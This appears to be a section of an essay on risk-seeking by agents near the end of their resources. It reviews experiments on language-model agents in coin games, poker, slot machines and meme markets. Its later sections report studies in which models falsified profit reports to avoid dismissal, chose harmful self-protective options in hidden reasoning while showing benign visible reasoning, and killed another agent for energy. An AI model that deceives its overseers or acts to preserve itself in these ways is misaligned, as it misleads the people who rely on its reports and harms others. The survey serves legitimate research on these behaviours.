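**Earlier intervention.** If a supervisor stops an agent while its budget still covers the largest possible loss, no one else has to pay. In the coin game, forbidding anyone with less than $8 from flipping the coin would be enough. Bank regulators apply this idea through prompt corrective action, although its effect is hard to isolate.

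Early intervention also stops some agents that would have recovered, and the trigger for intervening becomes a new limit. A bank that expects to fall just short of the required capital at its next inspection has a reason to gamble on reaching it. If the supervisor sets the trigger high enough, though, the money it gambles with belongs to its shareholders.

An agent with a budget large enough to cover all its possible losses no longer gains from passing them on, but its owner has little reason to provide the extra money. Suppose the owner of an agent with $1 and one round left adds $7. The agent's average final holding rises from $5.50 to $9, so the owner gets back only $3.50 of the $7. The other $3.50 protects whoever would have covered the agent's losses. Economists call this *debt overhang*, and it helps explain why owners of failing firms often refuse to invest more in them.

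Outsiders may therefore have to provide the money, and an agent that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid running out. A larger budget also covers losses only up to its size, so a bigger gamble could tempt the agent again.

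## Language-model agents with shrinking resources

A language model needs these remedies only if it gambles when its resources run low. This is hard to predict because no one specifies exactly what the model maximises. Its designers train it on text and on feedback about its answers, and a prompt then tells it what to do. If the prompt doesn't say what happens when its budget runs out, the model must infer it. Researchers have therefore tested how models behave in games and simulations.

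### Thirteen answers about two coins

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five models on their coin game, in which the player chooses between a certain $1 and a $10 coin flip. Each model started with $1. In the prompt, they described the model as a rational player who wants to maximise expected returns and asked for its first choice.

Three of the five (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are not.

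| Prompt | Best first choice | Three reasoning models | Two other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, as much thinking as needed | Coin | Coin | $1 for certain |
| Three rounds, answer fast | Coin | $1 for certain | Not reported |
| Ten rounds, as much thinking as needed | $1 for certain | $1 for certain | $1 for certain |

The researchers present these as illustrations and disclaim any statistical significance. They published 13 answers, one for each pairing of model and prompt, and a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

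The ten-round answers are weak evidence in any case, since a model that always takes the certain dollar gets this prompt right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right by faulty reasoning. It correctly worked backwards from the last round, but subtracted the full $10 for a lost flip although it had only $1 to lose. It therefore valued starting with the coin at $4.50 instead of $9. Both figures are below the $10 for starting with the certain dollar, so the mistake didn't change its choice. The same mistake would have led it to the wrong choice with three rounds left, but there it counted the loss correctly.

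The player must pay $10 after a bad flip, and play stops when the money runs out, but the prompt also doesn't specify whether the player still owes the other $9. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both wrote that a loss would leave them at −$9. If that debt counts, the certain dollar is the better choice even with three rounds left, because it leads to a gain of $3, compared with an average of $1 for starting with the coin. These two models may therefore have chosen correctly under their reading of the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote −$9 but chose the coin.

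A habit of caution could also explain the safe answers. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude models act as sellers in a simulated auction, with no threat of running out of resources. Each round, the seller set a minimum price between 0 and 100. A high minimum can raise the sale price but may leave the item unsold. The models' minimums averaged between 16 and 23, compared with 27 for people, and varied much less.

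### Poker with fewer chips

The poker experiment in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used newer models and far more decisions. Six models played no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet all their chips at any time. Each table had six players with 1,000 chips apiece, and the larger of the two forced bets was 10 chips. The researchers recorded how often each model entered a hand before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage.

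The models differed a great deal even with full stacks. Over 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. The three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23% and raised in between 6% and 15%.

The researchers then cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips, left the others unchanged, and ran each stack size ten times. In a separate test, they kept every stack at 1,000 and increased the larger forced bet from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 chips, so that everyone's chips covered fewer forced bets. The last two columns give the average change, in percentage points, for each of these three increases.

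| Model | Response when only its own stack shrank | Hands entered, per increase in forced bets | Hands raised, per increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Entered far fewer hands | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Entered clearly fewer | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Entered clearly fewer | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Entered slightly fewer | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Still entered many, but raised less at 100 chips | −2.3 | −3.7 |
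| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hardly changed | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Most models became more cautious as their chips ran down, and none made a desperate gamble when nearly out of chips. But the game gave them no reason to make one. The prompt doesn't include a target or the number of hands remaining. It includes an instruction to choose a legal action based on factors such as position and stack size, but no instruction to win as many chips as possible.

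Losing every chip doesn't seem to have put a model out of the game either. In one of the published sessions, Claude started the third hand with exactly 1,000 chips even though it had won the first. In another, GPT-5.4 had 1,000 at the start of hand 459. This suggests that stacks were reset for every hand, in which case a model that lost everything would have had 1,000 chips again for the next one.

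Limited liability doesn't reward gambling here, because a small stack caps the gain as well as the loss. Under the usual rules of poker, a player who bets 100 chips can win at most 100 from each opponent. A small stack also lowers the value of weak hands that might become very strong. These hands are worth a small bet mainly because they occasionally win a huge pot, which a player with 100 chips can't do. A model that enters fewer hands with a small stack may therefore be playing well.

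The experiment is still evidence against the idea that a small budget alone makes language models reckless. It doesn't show what they would do if they had 100 chips and needed 1,000 by the end of the session.

### Slot machines

Models gambled much more in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to behaviour that clinicians look for in human gamblers, and the researchers don't claim that models feel cravings. They tested six models, all small or fairly old by late 2026, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

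Each model started with $100 at a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so the model lost an average of 10% of whatever it staked. It could stop at any time, and the best plan was to stop at once. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose each bet, from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, spread over 32 versions of the prompt.

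Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy when bets were fixed, and between 5% and 72% did when the model could choose its bet size. Llama's bankruptcy rate rose the most, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

Larger bets explain only part of this. In a follow-up with three models, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet, but one group had to stake the maximum every time while the other could stake any amount up to it. The group with the choice went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points. Lee and colleagues then tested Llama with four betting rules.

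| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Choose one stake of up to $70 and keep it | 5% |
| Choose a new stake of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| Choose a new stake of up to $100 every round | 80% |

Being able to change the stake accounted for nearly all of the difference. Llama usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. The rules may have contributed, because a player who starts with $100 and loses a fixed $70 bet can't cover another. In a similar comparison, Llama placed no bet in 44 of its 100 fixed-stake games, so part of the gap comes from games it never started.

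This is costly risk-seeking. A gambler with a target should instead play boldly, making a few large bets and then leaving. With a maximum of $70, GPT-4o-mini typically bet $15–$20 a round for 17–20 rounds. Those bets total $255–$400 and lose $26–$40 on average.

Lee and colleagues measured each bet as a share of the model's remaining money. After a loss, this share rose by an average of 58% when the models could choose the size of their bets and 10% when the size was fixed. The models may have gambled more because they were running low, as people do when they chase losses to break even, but some of the rise is arithmetic. A model that bets $20 out of $100, loses, and bets $20 again has raised its share from 20% to 25% without changing its bet. The measure also counts any fall in the share as zero, so even random changes in the bet push the average up.

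With free bets, the share of its money that a model bet rose by 28% after a win. Arithmetic can't explain this as easily, because a win gives the model more money, which makes the same bet a smaller share of it. The models therefore seem to have raised their bets after wins as well as losses, and a shortfall can explain only the increases after losses.

Lee and colleagues also altered the internal calculations of two models while the models were choosing a bet. Gemma 2 9B bet more when the researchers removed the part of its internal state that tracked its remaining money. In this model at least, information about the balance appears to have restrained betting.

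### Goals that models set for themselves

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to testing a requirement. In each round, the same six models could leave or choose one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. The gambles with the highest and lowest variance had the same average loss, so a preference between them reflects variance alone. With some prompts, the model had to set its own goal. Each row below pools 4,800 games, and the ranges cover prompts with and without an instruction to maximise reward.

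| Prompt | Bankrupt | Highest-variance gamble, share of choices | Raised its target during the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 19% | 26–32% | 11–17% |
| Set your own goal | 36% | 38–42% | 48–50% |

Goal-setting led five of the six models to choose the highest-variance gamble more often. This is the best evidence so far that something like a requirement makes language models seek variance, as the theory predicts for games that lose money on average. Telling the models to maximise reward had little effect, so general encouragement to do well doesn't explain the result.

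But these goals weren't true requirements. Models faced no penalty for missing them. An agent that only needs to reach a target should stop when it gets there, but these models often raised theirs. The instruction to set a goal may also have implied that the user wanted them to keep playing. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by fixing the target in advance and varying how far away it was.

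### Harmful memes as a gamble

In *MemeEconomy*, the threat of elimination raised the average rate at which models picked harmful memes from about 43% to 58%. The increase ranged from 7 percentage points for Mistral's small model to 26 for Qwen3-235B. This resembles gambling for resurrection. Harmful memes often had the highest possible payoff, but the simulated platform removed 30% of them, and Sakib and colleagues calculate that the harmful choice had a lower average payoff in every event.

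The models didn't know those averages, though, only that a harmful meme might be removed. If they believed that offensive content earns more on average, as Sakib and colleagues suspect, they were trying to maximise their earnings but had the facts wrong. A harmful meme also breaks a norm as well as adding risk, so a model that picked more of them under pressure may have become more willing to gamble, to do harm, or both.

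The models showed little sign of gambling more when they were further behind, as they should if being behind was the reason they gambled. They adopted the riskier strategy from the first round and kept to it, with no clear trend over the game. When all ten competed in one market, they picked harmful memes 37.2% of the time when above the median score and 37.8% when below it. This is an imperfect test because the median isn't the elimination threshold, but it suggests that the models responded more to the description of their situation than to their actual position.

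The agents didn't become careful after moderation removed a meme, either. They picked a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't deter. But the comparison mixes different models. Gemma3-27B picked harmful memes 92% of the time and had a quarter of its posts removed, so it would appear often in the post-removal group even if removals had no effect on its behaviour.

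In one variation, three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, and their harmful choices rose by another 9 percentage points on average. Limited liability could explain the increase, since the client bears the loss, but so could eagerness to help the client win.

### Breaking rules to avoid being shut down

Other experiments threaten a model with shutdown and offer it a dishonest or harmful way out. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a company's financial manager and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. Each model handled five years of accounts in each of five runs. All 40 reports for the two profitable years were accurate. For the three loss-making years, the models reported false profits in 7, 10 and then 14 of each year's 20 reports.

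Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which the model can either behave properly and perhaps be shut down, or protect itself at other people's expense. They asked 20 models to write one line of thought for users to see and another that would stay hidden, and to make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option 0.9% of the time in the visible thought and 92.7% of the time in the hidden one. The figures for Claude Opus 4.1 were 1.5% and 2.9%, and it refused to choose in about a third of cases. Asking for a hidden thought may prompt a model to play a deceptive character, so these percentages don't necessarily predict what it would do in a real job.

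These results are worrying, but they don't show a preference for variance. Suppose an agent is certain to be dismissed if it reports honestly and has a 30% chance of dismissal if it lies. If it wants to keep its position, it has a selfish reason to lie, however much it dislikes risk. The harmful option is risky for the company and the public but may be safer for the agent. To learn about the agent's attitude to variance, we would need to know how likely it thought it was to keep its position under each option, which the scenarios don't specify.

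The same applies to a simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). Two agents started side by side with little energy and no food in sight, and either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. According to the instructions, an attack simply succeeded, so attacking was a reliable way to live longer, and a cautious agent with no scruples would have attacked.

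Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, which would be a drop from five trials to one.

In another task, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area that would kill them. Four models obeyed in only a third of trials, while three always did. Refusing to enter the poison doesn't show a preference about variance either, because death was certain. The two tasks also don't show a consistent preference for survival, since Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but walked into the poison in all of them.

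Designers need different remedies for the two behaviors. A CVaR limit or a variance penalty could restrain a model that takes permitted gambles when it is behind, but would do little about a model that falsifies accounts to secure its position. Preventing that requires better oversight, or training that makes the model less likely to deceive.

### A test that would separate the causes

A good experiment would compare each model with itself at different budgets, because models differ in how bold they are to begin with. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models on flying a drone, assessing patients and investing money. Five kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. If one model had a small budget and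 another a large one, a difference in their choices could come from either the budget or the model.

The experiment would then separately vary the budget, the requirement, the horizon and who bears the loss. A few changes to the coin game's prompt can do this. In the first four versions below, the model's score is the money it finishes with. In the last two, it succeeds only if it finishes with the required amount.

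| Version | Money now | Rounds left | Requirement | Does a debt count against the model? | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | 1 | None | No | Coin |
| Larger budget | $50 | 1 | None | No | $1 for certain |
| Longer horizon | $5 | 10 | None | No | $1 for certain |
| Full liability | $5 | 1 | None | Yes | $1 for certain |
| Full liability, target within reach | $5 | 1 | $6 | Yes | $1 for certain |
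| Full liability, distant target | $5 | 1 | $15 | Yes | Coin |

A model with a fixed risk preference would make the same choice in every row. A model that takes risks whenever its budget is low would flip the coin in every row except the second. A model that follows the incentives would switch between the options in the pattern the table shows. To test whether a model prefers variance for its own sake, the researchers could add a choice between two options with the same average, at a budget large enough to cover any loss.

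The prompt would have to state all of this, including what happens to a debt, which the original coin prompt left open. It should also separate gambling from rule-breaking by offering four options instead of two: a steady and a variable option that the rules allow, and one of each that they forbid. A model that switches from the permitted steady option to the permitted variable one when it falls behind is gambling. If it switches to the forbidden steady option, it is breaking a rule to avoid risk. *MemeEconomy* can't distinguish these behaviors because its harmful option was both forbidden and variable.

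Such a test needs about 80 independent trials of each version for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in gambling from 20% to 40% of choices, by the usual statistical standard. The trials should use several wordings, given how much one sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour. They should include both quick and careful answers, since all three reasoning models in the coin trials switched to the certain dollar when told to hurry. Researchers would also have to repeat the trials on current models, because even GPT-5.4, among the newest in these experiments, is no longer one of the most advanced.
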